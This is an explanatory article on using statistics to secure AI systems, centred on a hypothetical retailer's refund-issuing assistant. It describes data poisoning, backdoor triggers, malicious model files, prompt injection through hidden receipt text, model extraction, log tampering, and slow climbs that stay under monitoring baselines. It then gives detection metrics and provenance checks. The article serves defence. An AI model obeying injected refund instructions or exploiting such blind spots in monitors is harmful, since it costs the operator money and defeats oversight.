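# Data science for the security of AI systems: detecting anomalies, finding vulnerabilities and predicting attacks

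## What can be attacked in an AI system, and what data scientists contribute

Data science for AI security is the use of statistics and machine learning to protect AI systems against people who try to mislead them, copy them or use them to steal. An AI system is a trained model together with its data, software, tools, users and the machines it runs on. The model is a program containing a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit the training data. Nobody can simply read these numbers to see whether an intruder has changed the model's behaviour. Much of the defence therefore involves measuring what goes into the system and what comes out, and checking whether either looks wrong.

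Data scientists do that kind of measuring all the time, but they are not used to having an opponent. Customers don't change their shopping habits to spoil a sales forecast, whereas a fraudster whose claims a filter keeps rejecting will rewrite them until one gets through. Someone who learns how a detector works and changes the attack accordingly is called an adaptive attacker, and the study of attacks on learned models is called adversarial machine learning. AI security is broader than that field, since an intruder with a stolen password can do a lot of damage without knowing anything about machine learning.

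### Where the attacks enter

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model, a model that reads and produces text. The retailer bought the model from a supplier and trained it further on its own past support conversations. When a customer asks something, software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. A smaller model, downloaded from a public repository, classifies the damage in photographs of goods as real or fake. The assistant can also use a payment tool to refund up to $200 by itself, which makes it an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools over many steps.

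Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The retailer's assistant is exposed to this because it is trained on old support conversations, so anyone who has chatted with the support desk has written some of its training data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several forms of poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker changes the recorded answers, for example by marking fraudulent claims as genuine. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because every planted record looks legitimate and carries the correct label, but together the records cause the model to misjudge one particular later case. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the assistant might handle every claim properly except those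 with a certain odd phrase in the order note, which it approves. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the phrase.

Insiders can poison training data without special skills. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, one respondent described employees at a partner company who labelled training data. The respondent said these employees felt that automation threatened their jobs, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

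The photograph model poses a different risk because it arrives as a file. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. A malicious model file in such a format gives the attacker control of the machine before the model has processed any photographs, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack. Even a file without malicious code might contain a model that somebody has already backdoored.

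Once the assistant is live, the easiest attack is probably prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input, often inside a document or web page, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a customer could upload a PDF receipt with a line of white text on a white background saying that the order qualifies for a full refund. The model receives the retailer's rules, the customer's question and the receipt as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker who can edit the retailer's returns policy can also affect other customers' conversations, because the search software will deliver the planted text to the model there too.

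The photograph model has its own weakness, evasion, which Grosse and colleagues define as altering an input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. Changes to the pixels that no human would notice can turn "undamaged" into "damaged". Researchers compute such changes carefully, but real fraudsters may find them by trial and error. An interviewee in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) described common criminals exploiting gaps in an AI system to run semi-automated fraud, probably without having heard of the research field.

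Other attackers use queries to copy the model or learn about its training data. In model extraction, they collect the model's answers to many queries and use them to copy its abilities. When they train another model on those answers, this is called distillation. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. Model inversion reconstructs some of the training data, which for the retailer would mean names and complaints from old support conversations. Any single query of this kind may look innocent, so defenders can detect the attack only from the pattern across thousands of queries, if at all.

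An attacker can also steal credentials, such as an employee's login or the API key that one program uses to identify itself to another. Depending on whose credentials they are, the attacker can then rewrite the returns policy, download the model or raise the refund limit.

Many of these routes end at the refund tool. An injected instruction can produce an embarrassing answer if the assistant can only talk, but it can lose the retailer money if the assistant can issue refunds. Misuse of tools is hard to detect because each action can be within the rules even when the overall pattern is wrong. For example, the assistant might send forty refunds to the same card in one night, each below the limit and requested with the right key.

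### Detecting, discovering, predicting

People often use "finding attacks" to mean three different tasks: detecting an attack under way, discovering a weakness, and predicting a future attack. These tasks need different data, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

Detection means finding out whether someone is attacking now or has already done so, using records such as messages, logins, queries and refunds. One method is anomaly detection, which flags records that differ from a model of normal behaviour. This method is indirect, because unusual records can be harmless and attacks can look normal. For example, it may flag a harmless rush of refund claims after a faulty batch of kettles but miss a thief who files two modest claims a week.

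Testers can find a weakness without a real attacker. For example, they can hide an instruction to make a payment in a receipt and check whether the AI assistant follows it. One successful attempt proves that the weakness exists, but even a thousand failed attempts don't rule it out, because a different wording might work.

Prediction estimates the probability of a future event, such as that the retailer will suffer a breach next year, or that a particular known flaw in its software will be the next one attackers exploit. These probabilities can be checked only over many cases, after the period has ended.

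*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), a study that forecast breaches of organisations, compares detection to diagnosing a patient who may already be ill, and prediction to judging whether a healthy person will fall ill. The comparison can be extended to discovering vulnerabilities, which is like noticing that the healthy person was never vaccinated. The study used 258 features that an outsider can measure, including badly configured mail servers and spam coming from an organisation's network. A badly configured mail server is not an attack, and according to the paper such faults need not be directly related to a vulnerability, but they suggest that the network is poorly managed. The study measured the misconfigurations before the period in which the breaches occurred, because with data gathered afterwards it would have been detecting breaches rather than predicting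 them.

Official vocabulary doesn't separate these tasks cleanly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines security monitoring as "measuring where the system is potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks and misuse". Taken literally, this covers only the discovery of vulnerabilities. The accompanying question, whether the system is secure against attacks and misuse, is broader. A company that based its monitoring plan on the definition alone could test its assistant every week without ever checking the logs for attacks.

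### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the retailer builds a detector for injected instructions and tries it on 1,000 conversations that staff have checked by hand. Twenty contained an attack. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The **true positive rate**, or recall, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless records that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. **Precision** is the share of flagged records that are real attacks, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The **base rate** is the share of all records that are attacks, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. For a forecast, the base rate would be the share of organisations or vulnerabilities that attackers hit during the forecast period.

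In this table, three out of four alarms are false even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because that 5% applies to harmless conversations, which outnumber attacks 49 to 1. It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with precision and wrongly conclude that 95% of alarms are real. Precision also falls as attacks get rarer, even when the detector is no worse. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 980 conversations in 1,000, while this one is right about 947.

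Most detectors produce a score, and a person sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The table shows the results for one threshold. **ROC AUC** measures the quality of the scores without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless record, and guessing would achieve 50%. A rough version can be calculated from the table using two scores, high for flagged and low for unflagged. Pairing every attack with every harmless conversation gives 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. The attack has the higher score in 16 × 931 = 14,896 of them and the lower score in 4 × 49 = 196. The other 4,508 are ties, and each counts as half, so the ROC AUC is (14,896 + 2,254) / 19,600, or 87.5%. Finer scores would break the ties and shift the figure somewhat.

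ROC AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a high score looks just as impressive whether attacks make up 2% of conversations or 0.002%. True and false positive rates don't depend on it either. Liu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for their forecasts, but an insurer can't work out from these rates alone how many of the organisations it marks as risky will suffer a breach.

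The retailer knows about the four missed attacks in the table only because staff read all 1,000 conversations. In live use nobody reads the unflagged ones, and a missed attack may show up in the accounts weeks later or never. Data scientists call the record of what really happened ground truth, and in security it usually leaves out the attacks that went undetected. The problem is worse in discovery, because no one knows how many weaknesses there were to find.

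### What each profession knows

Data scientists and security analysts look at the same data differently. According to Kakkad and colleagues, security professionals see data as something to guard and think about access levels, authorisation and integrity, while machine learning professionals see data as a resource for analysis. A data science team knows where the training data came from, which errors the model usually makes, and what normal activity looks like. Security analysts know how intruders move through a network, which machines and accounts exist, how to preserve evidence before logs are overwritten, and who has the authority to shut a system down.

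If the retailer's assistant went from approving 11% of refund claims to approving 19% overnight, the data scientist could rule out a new model version and a product recall, and might notice that the extra claims came with almost identical receipts. The model's data could not show whether the accounts making those claims belonged to real customers. The analyst could find out that somebody had opened all of them within an hour through one hosting provider, then freeze them and save the logs. Working alone, the analyst would have seen valid logins and authorised refunds and had no reason to investigate. The data scientist, without the analyst, could make matters worse by attributing the change to drift (a gradual shift in the data that a system receives) and retraining the model on the fraudulent claims, which would teach it to treat the fraud as normal.

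A fault can also be mistaken for an attack. A respondent to Grosse and colleagues reported that a new version of a malware-detecting model did worse than the old one because one family of malware had swamped its training data. This looked like a poisoning attack, but a badly configured filter had caused it.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In small firms, these were sometimes the same person. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against manipulation because large companies publish them. One engineer expected attackers to fool the system eventually and wanted to know the worst possible outcome. Kumar and colleagues call machine learning environments "illegible" to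 analysts, who have no view of their operation. They recommend that developers log important events and send them to the monitoring systems that analysts already use.

Few people have both kinds of training. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, 34.5% about security, and 30.2% about both. In the fifteen interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, thirteen interviewees mentioned a conventional defence such as passwords or encryption, but only eight mentioned one specific to machine learning, often as a routine step in building the model that they didn't think of as security. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which takes its title from a practitioner's remark, traces the shortage of defences to three causes: employers offer little motivation or training,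 practitioners can't assess their own risk, and organisations put other goals first.

Six years after Kumar's interviews, the people NIST consulted still reported a shortage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. (The report elsewhere mentions over 250 participants, while its workshop lists add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into themes. Participants named hiring qualified experts and training existing staff as barriers, and one warned that an organisation without enough AI experts would have blind spots and be overconfident. Rao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that security teams may lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI. Who should do the monitoring and how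 to respond to an anomaly both came up several times as open questions. This method collects opinions and can't show how many organisations have the problem, but the complaints match what the interview studies found.

### How common the work is

In 2020, few organisations were securing their machine learning systems. Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 organisations, and of the 25 that gave a usable answer, three said that they secured these systems and 22 said that they did not. Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. One analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". If anything, the sample overstates how prepared industry was, since 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields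 and ten were cybersecurity organisations.

When Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent their AI systems, 24 (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five involved self-driving vehicles misreading images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. One of the remaining three descriptions was vague. The other replies described data breaches, botnets and thieves mining cryptocurrency on company machines, or gave too little detail to classify. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners weren't worried because companies gave outsiders little access to their models, so there was not much to attack. A public assistant with a refund tool is more exposed, so conclusions from 2022 probably don't carry over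 to it.

Recent figures are larger, but they come from IBM, which sells security products and services. IBM sponsors and analyses a yearly study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute carries out. More than 20% of organisations in the 2026 edition reported a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), up from 13% in 2025, the first year the study looked at AI security (IBM, 2025). The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), so conventional security skills matter a great deal here. Model inversion and prompt injection were the costliest kinds of AI incident, averaging $6.07 million and $5.89 million respectively, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

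All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 20% is therefore a share of breached organisations, and nobody can read from it how likely an average company is to see its AI attacked. The rise from 13% may partly reflect that more companies now run AI systems that someone could attack. (IBM's much-repeated figure of one in four malicious breaches being "AI-enabled" is a separate matter: it counts attackers who use AI, whatever they attack.)

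IBM also reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, while 40% of all the organisations studied used such controls on models and data. Taken at face value, organisations with controls were less common among the victims than in the whole sample. This may be because controls help, because organisations that use them are careful in other ways too, or because people judge their controls more harshly after a breach.

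The people involved seem to cooperate rarely. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026), a trade-press account of the same study, reports that nearly seven in ten breached organisations had no policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use, and that fewer than one in five coordinated their AI governance and security teams. Governance staff are not data scientists, so the second figure is only a rough proxy for the divide that Kumar and colleagues described.

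Mink and colleagues describe a statistician who thinks that security is someone else's field, but the newest survey evidence on this attitude is thin. Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, they had only twelve respondents, recruited around 2023, so one changed answer could change whether a result was statistically significant. IBM's figures on how companies use their own AI agents come from a much larger sample. Half of the breached organisations used agents to hunt for, respond to and contain threats, while only 18% used them to scan for and manage vulnerabilities. These agents protect company systems of every kind, not only AI systems.

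## Choosing what to record and defining normal behaviour

A data scientist can look for attacks only in the records that were kept. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends forty refunds to one card. If the log shows only calls to the refund tool, the team can't tell whether the refunds went to one thief or to forty customers. If each record also includes the card, counting refunds per card reveals the theft. The team must therefore work out in advance what trace an attack would leave and which field the software needs to record to capture it. One participant in the NIST workshops complained to Rao and colleagues that "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

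### From an attack to a log field

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models. They divide the application's work into eight stages, from the customer's first message to the delivered answer, and list the stages where each threat enters and the records that would reveal it. They argue that testing covers only the attacks testers thought of, and that a filter on single messages can't detect a pattern spread over several stages. This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how many attacks such records would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. It also leaves out attacks on training data before release.

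For the retailer's assistant, the list might look like this. Most of the traces come from Zhang and colleagues, and the timings are rough estimates for an invented company. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Attack | Trace | Fields to record | How soon the trace appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a receipt | Commands in text that should only describe a purchase, followed by a refund | Text extracted from the upload, tool calls in the same conversation | Seconds |
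| Planted text in the returns policy | Unexpected edit, then the same document behind many odd answers | Document ID, content hash, editor, time of edit | At the edit if someone checks, otherwise days |
| Misuse of the refund tool | Many refunds to one card, each below the limit | Tool name, amount, card, account, time | Hours |
| Copying the model | Thousands of near-identical queries, often just under the usage limit | Account or API key, query text, time | Days to weeks |
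| Poisoned support conversations | Bursts of similar chats or ratings from a few sources | Account, network address, rating, list of chats used in each training run | Weeks, or only after retraining |
| Swapped model file | Hash differs from that of the approved file | Hash of the loaded file, uploader, time | When the file loads |

The last column determines how long the retailer must keep its logs. A team that deletes queries after seven days won't notice someone copying the model over six weeks.

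Companies can take names for some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records that software keeps about its own operation. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for the conversation ID, the tool and its arguments, the retrieved documents and much else, but doesn't cover everything in the table. The entry for a retrieved document should contain at least an ID and a relevance score. The ID stays the same when someone rewrites the returns policy, so the retailer needs to add the content hash. The list also has no field for the customer's account, which has to come from elsewhere in the log.

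The default settings are a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name, but makes its arguments and results, retrieved documents and the text of all messages optional. A retailer that accepts the defaults will therefore log forty refund calls without recording which card was refunded.

Sampling can lose the evidence too. Busy services often keep only a fraction of their records, and a random 1% sample would probably contain none of the forty refunds. Some software also shortens long messages to save space. Zhang and colleagues warn that models are more likely to follow instructions near the end of their input, so cutting off the end of a message may remove the attack from the log.

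The field names are not final. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on a vendor's website, the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Teams that adopt the names now should expect some to change, and a detector that reads a renamed field may stop working without anyone noticing.

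### Scattered, private and altered logs

The model's supplier, the payment company, the cloud host and perhaps the maker of the search software each hold some of the retailer's records. Participants in the NIST workshops named logging across such distributed infrastructure as a barrier. If every component copies the same conversation ID into its own log, the team can join the records without relying on each company's clock. But the supplier may not share its logs, and Rao and colleagues cite work noting that a company can't legally share activity logs containing personal data without consent. Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous audit logging infeasible when outsiders can see only a model's inputs and outputs, and they ask cloud providers to expose a limited set of further signals. The retailer can still record both the model it requested and the model that answered, which OpenTelemetry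 keeps as separate fields, so that it is less likely to mistake a supplier's update for an attack.

OpenTelemetry's defaults are cautious to protect privacy, since customers type addresses, complaints and sometimes card numbers into a chat. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the log. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical travel assistant that books a flight correctly but logs the customer's card number and security code in readable form. They suggest tracking the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before logging them, and monitoring who reads the logs.

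Replacing each card number with a code computed using a secret key is better than blanking it out, which would protect customers but also hide the forty refunds. The same card always gives the same code, so an analyst can count refunds per card without seeing the number. If the codes were computed without a key, an intruder could compute them for all possible card numbers and look up the ones in the log. The log still isn't anonymous, since timestamps and details of what someone did may be enough to identify them.

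Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models, goes further by showing analysts groups of conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group without private details. Clio withholds groups that are too small. A similar tool at the retailer could report that conversations about damaged kettles had tripled in a week, without an analyst having to read any of them.

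Group summaries leave out detail. A thief who files two modest claims a week doesn't stand out in the kettle group, and a new trick tried by three people may fall below the minimum group size. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They also acknowledge that the tool can't definitively determine users' intent, which is a serious limitation when honest and fraudulent refund claims use the same words. The retailer could use group summaries to notice new trends, but it would still need the individual records, under strict access rules, to find out who received the money.

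An attacker who gets into the system may also change its logs. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding assistant that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker feeds it false reports that a secure library keeps failing and a malicious one works, and the assistant starts recommending the malicious one. To catch such tampering, they suggest comparing the events that programs sent with the events that arrived. The retailer has a better check in the payment company's records. If the payment company counts 1,240 refunds in a month and the assistant's log contains 1,200, someone should investigate why forty are missing.

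Logs are also safer in storage where the assistant's credentials can add records but not edit or delete them. Each record can include a hash of the previous one, so that a record changed later no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the program that writes the records, because the entries can then be false when they are first written.

### Describing normal behaviour

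A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that a team compares new records against. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of teaching material on secure AI systems, breaks the comparison into four steps. The team chooses the periods to compare, summarises the data from each, calculates how much the summaries differ, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

The reference period can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward so that it always covers, say, the last four weeks. A short period gives an unstable baseline, and a long one may reflect habits that customers have since changed. The baseline should also account for weekly cycles. If people write to the shop mostly on weekday mornings, 300 messages at 10 a.m. on a Monday may be ordinary while the same number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is not. Each hour can be compared with the same hour in earlier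 weeks, but eight weeks of data provide only eight values for each of the week's 168 hours. It is therefore often better to pool similar hours, such as all weekday mornings.

Different kinds of user need different baselines too. Ninety requests a day would be strange for a shopper but routine for a marketplace seller whose software checks every order. With one baseline for everybody, the retailer would either get constant alarms about sellers or miss someone using a shopper's account to copy the model. The retailer should assign users to groups based on something hard to fake, because a thief will register as a seller if that only takes ticking a box. A new account has no history, so the retailer must judge it by its group's baseline.

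For a single number such as requests per day, one common measure is the robust z-score:

z = 0.6745 × (today's value − median) / MAD

The median is the middle value when the team sorts the past values by size. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the middle value of the past values' distances from the median. Suppose an account made 33, 35, 38, 40, 43, 45 and 47 requests on seven comparable days. The median is 40. The sorted distances from it are 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 7, so the MAD is 5. If the account makes 90 requests today, which is 50 above the median, z = 0.6745 × 50 / 5 = 6.7. The constant 0.6745 puts z on the scale of standard deviations for data that follow a bell curve.

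The median makes the score robust to past attacks that nobody noticed. If the busiest of the seven days had been an attack with 400 requests instead of 47, the median would still be 40 and the MAD still 5. The mean would have risen to about 91, and today's 90 requests would have looked normal.

A score of 6.7 would be extremely unlikely if request counts followed a normal distribution, but they don't follow one closely, and legitimate customers sometimes have days of very unusual activity. The formula also fails for an account that made no requests on most past days, because its MAD is zero and the score would require dividing by zero. For such accounts, the team sets a minimum MAD or uses the group's value.

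### Comparing whole distributions

Sometimes the total stays the same while the mix changes. The population stability index compares the shares of several categories:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of conversations used to be about deliveries, 30% about products and 20% about refunds, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Deliveries contribute −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, products contribute nothing, and refunds contribute 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, which gives a PSI of about 0.063.

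A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as a minor change, and would therefore class this one as minor even though refund conversations have grown by half. With 10,000 conversations a day, that is an extra 1,000 requests for money a day. The rule also ignores the amount of data. The new mix could easily be due to chance in 30 conversations, but not in 10,000. If a category is new, its old share is zero and the formula is undefined, so analysts replace the zero with a small number. For security work it is better to report new categories separately, because they may well be the most interesting.

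The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids categories and compares two sets of numbers directly, such as message lengths last month and this week. For every length x, it calculates the share of messages no longer than x in each set. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = largest value of |new share up to x − old share up to x|

Suppose 60% of last month's messages had at most 200 characters, compared with 45% this week, and no other length gives a larger gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is then 0.15. If the distribution of lengths hasn't changed, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time, where n is the number of messages in each set. That cut-off is 0.086 for 500 messages, so a D of 0.15 is probably a real change, but it is 0.19 for 100 messages, where the same D is only weak evidence of one.

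This test works very badly when attacks are rare. Suppose attacks go from none to 0.1% of messages and nothing else changes. Then D can't exceed 0.001, because 99.9% of the messages come from the same distribution as before. Even with a million messages in each set, the cut-off is about 0.002, twice the largest gap the attack could cause. The stability index barely changes either, so tests on all the traffic can only detect attacks that make up a larger share of it.

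Testing a narrower slice of messages helps if the team guesses the right slice. A thousand attacks are 0.1% of a million messages, but if they are all among the 5,000 messages sent by new accounts asking for refunds, they make up 20% of that slice. The cut-off for that slice is only 0.027. But a team that tests 1,000 slices at the 5% level should expect about fifty alarms from chance alone.

Message length is a crude description of what people write. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings. It needs a similarity measure that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and then combines three averages:

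MMD² = average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of old–new pairs

If the two sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. Suppose old messages have an average similarity of 0.62 to each other, new messages 0.66 to each other, and old messages 0.58 to new ones. Then MMD² = 0.62 + 0.66 − 1.16 = 0.12. To see whether chance could produce this, the team mixes all the messages, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the 1,000 random splits reach 0.12, customers are probably now writing about different things or in different ways.

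MMD can detect changes that no single measurement would show, but it doesn't identify the messages responsible, and the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of messages. The result also depends on how quickly the similarity measure falls with distance. If the supplier replaces the embedding model, every message's embedding changes and the team must recompute the baseline.

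### Slow changes

All these comparisons may miss a change that is too small to stand out on any one day. A cumulative sum chart, often called CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's value − usual value − slack)

The slack is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the increase the team wants to catch. Suppose the assistant usually issues 100 refunds a day, give or take 10, and the slack is 5. If a thief adds 10 refunds a day, a daily total of 110 is unremarkable, but each such day adds 110 − 100 − 5 = 5 to the sum. If the alarm level is 40, the sum reaches it on about the eighth day, depending on ordinary variation.

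If the thief adds only four refunds a day, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and the chart may take a very long time to raise an alarm. At the assistant's limit of $200 per refund, this could cost the retailer up to $292,000 a year. With less slack, the chart would detect the theft sooner but raise more false alarms.

### Changes without attacks, and attacks without alarms

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not why. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* mentions a medical case in which COVID-19, rather than an attacker, caused a shift that a drift detector picked up but the overall accuracy figures had not revealed. Zhang and colleagues note that inputs may shift after a product launch or when someone floods the system with chosen phrases, and a faulty update can have similar effects. In one of their examples, a broken data pipeline fills a legal assistant's document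 collection with outdated case law.

The retailer can check for some harmless causes by keeping a dated list of its own changes, such as promotions, product recalls, new model versions and edits to the returns policy. If a shift doesn't match anything on the list, security analysts can check whether the accounts involved belong to real customers.

The opposite failure occurs when an attacker moves slowly and the baseline follows. Suppose the retailer scores each account against the median and MAD of its previous 28 days. An account that normally makes 40 requests a day adds one more request every day to copy the model. Once the window contains only days from this climb, today's value is always 14.5 above the median, and the MAD is 7. The robust z-score therefore stays at 0.6745 × 14.5 / 7 = 1.4 while the climb continues. After 180 days the account makes 220 requests a day and has never had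 a suspicious score. Against the original baseline, with its median of 40 and MAD of 5, the score would be 24. A faster climb isn't much easier to detect, because adding ten more requests each day multiplies both 14.5 and 7 by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related attack, which they present as an example and not an observed case. Someone gradually feeds unusual jargon to a public assistant until the system accepts malicious requests phrased the same way. The attack would need an application that learns from its conversations or keeps updating its baseline of normal ones, since ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. They propose measuring drift against a fixed "golden" reference that the team has checked.

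But a fixed reference goes out of date, and after a year of legitimate growth it would flag half the customers. The retailer can run both, using the sliding baseline to catch sudden jumps and the fixed one to catch slow climbs. It can also limit how far the sliding baseline may move without a person's approval. With a limit of 5% a month, the baseline of 40 could reach only about 54 in six months, and the account making 220 requests a day would stand out. The team also needs to check the reference data, because if somebody was already copying the model when the data were collected, the copying will count as normal.

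## Checking training data and reference documents for tampering

The retailer wants to retrain its assistant on 200,000 past support conversations, and some of the people who wrote them may have planted malicious text. The checks range from comparing hashes, which takes seconds, to training a model on the suspect data and examining what it has learned. The quicker checks should come first, partly because they produce records that the slower ones rely on, such as which account wrote which conversation.

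### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. The agency wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (22 May 2025), addresses the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice suits a retailer too.

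A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. The retailer would hash each conversation on arrival and require anyone who changes it to sign the new version. Software would then check the hashes and signatures before each training run. The guidance advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails. If an employee relabels 300 fraudulent claims as genuine, either the changed records will carry that employee's signature or the check will fail.

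A matching hash proves only that the data has not changed since it was hashed. If a customer typed poisoned text into the retailer's chat window before then, the hash will cover that text too and will still match.

Some large public image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the pictures. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures, an attack called split-view poisoning. According to the NSA, controlling enough of a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the publisher lists a hash of the original picture with each address, users can discard every file that has changed.

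Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot and get the edits into the dataset before anyone reverts them. Hashes don't prevent this. The guidance cites an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. It suggests snapshotting pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash, and legitimate pages change often. Knowing which site a page came from isn't enough either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can get text into training data through public comment sections, so a page from a respectable newspaper may include a paragraph by a stranger. The retailer's chat database has the same problem, so its provenance records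 should include the account behind each message.

### Formats, duplicates and labels

A schema check compares each record with a list of permitted fields and values. It would catch a conversation dated next year, a satisfaction rating of 7 out of 5, or a label from an employee who had already left. Attackers who use the normal chat window produce valid records, so this check mostly finds faults and clumsy tampering.

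An attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned records may reuse the same text. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, the team can split each text into overlapping five-word sequences and calculate:

similarity = number of sequences in both texts / number of sequences in either text

Two refund chats that contain 40 different sequences between them and share 34 are 85% similar. The NSA recommends removing duplicates because even accidental ones can distort training. The retailer should check who sent the duplicates before deleting them, since sixty near-copies from accounts opened in the same week are evidence of an attack.

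Checking label consistency takes more computation because it requires training. The team splits its labelled photographs into ten parts, trains a model on nine, predicts the labels of the tenth, and repeats this until every photograph has a prediction. It then lists for review the photographs whose label differs from the prediction. Suppose 300 of 10,000 photographs were mislabelled by accident and 50 deliberately. If the check finds 80% of each, the list will contain 240 accidental errors and 40 deliberate ones, along with some unusual photographs whose labels are right. Reviewers can't tell from the pictures which errors were deliberate, but they might be able to from the provenance record, for example if 38 of the 40 came from one contractor.

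A backdoor can pass this check. If all ten parts contain photographs with the trigger, the model learns to associate the trigger with "real damage", and its predictions match the false labels. Clean-label poison also passes, because its labels are correct.

### Looking for unusual texts

The guidance also recommends anomaly detection before training. One approach is to compute an embedding of each text and flag texts whose embeddings are far from the others. Another uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is high for gibberish.

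Recent attempts to detect tampering in data for language models have mostly failed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers.

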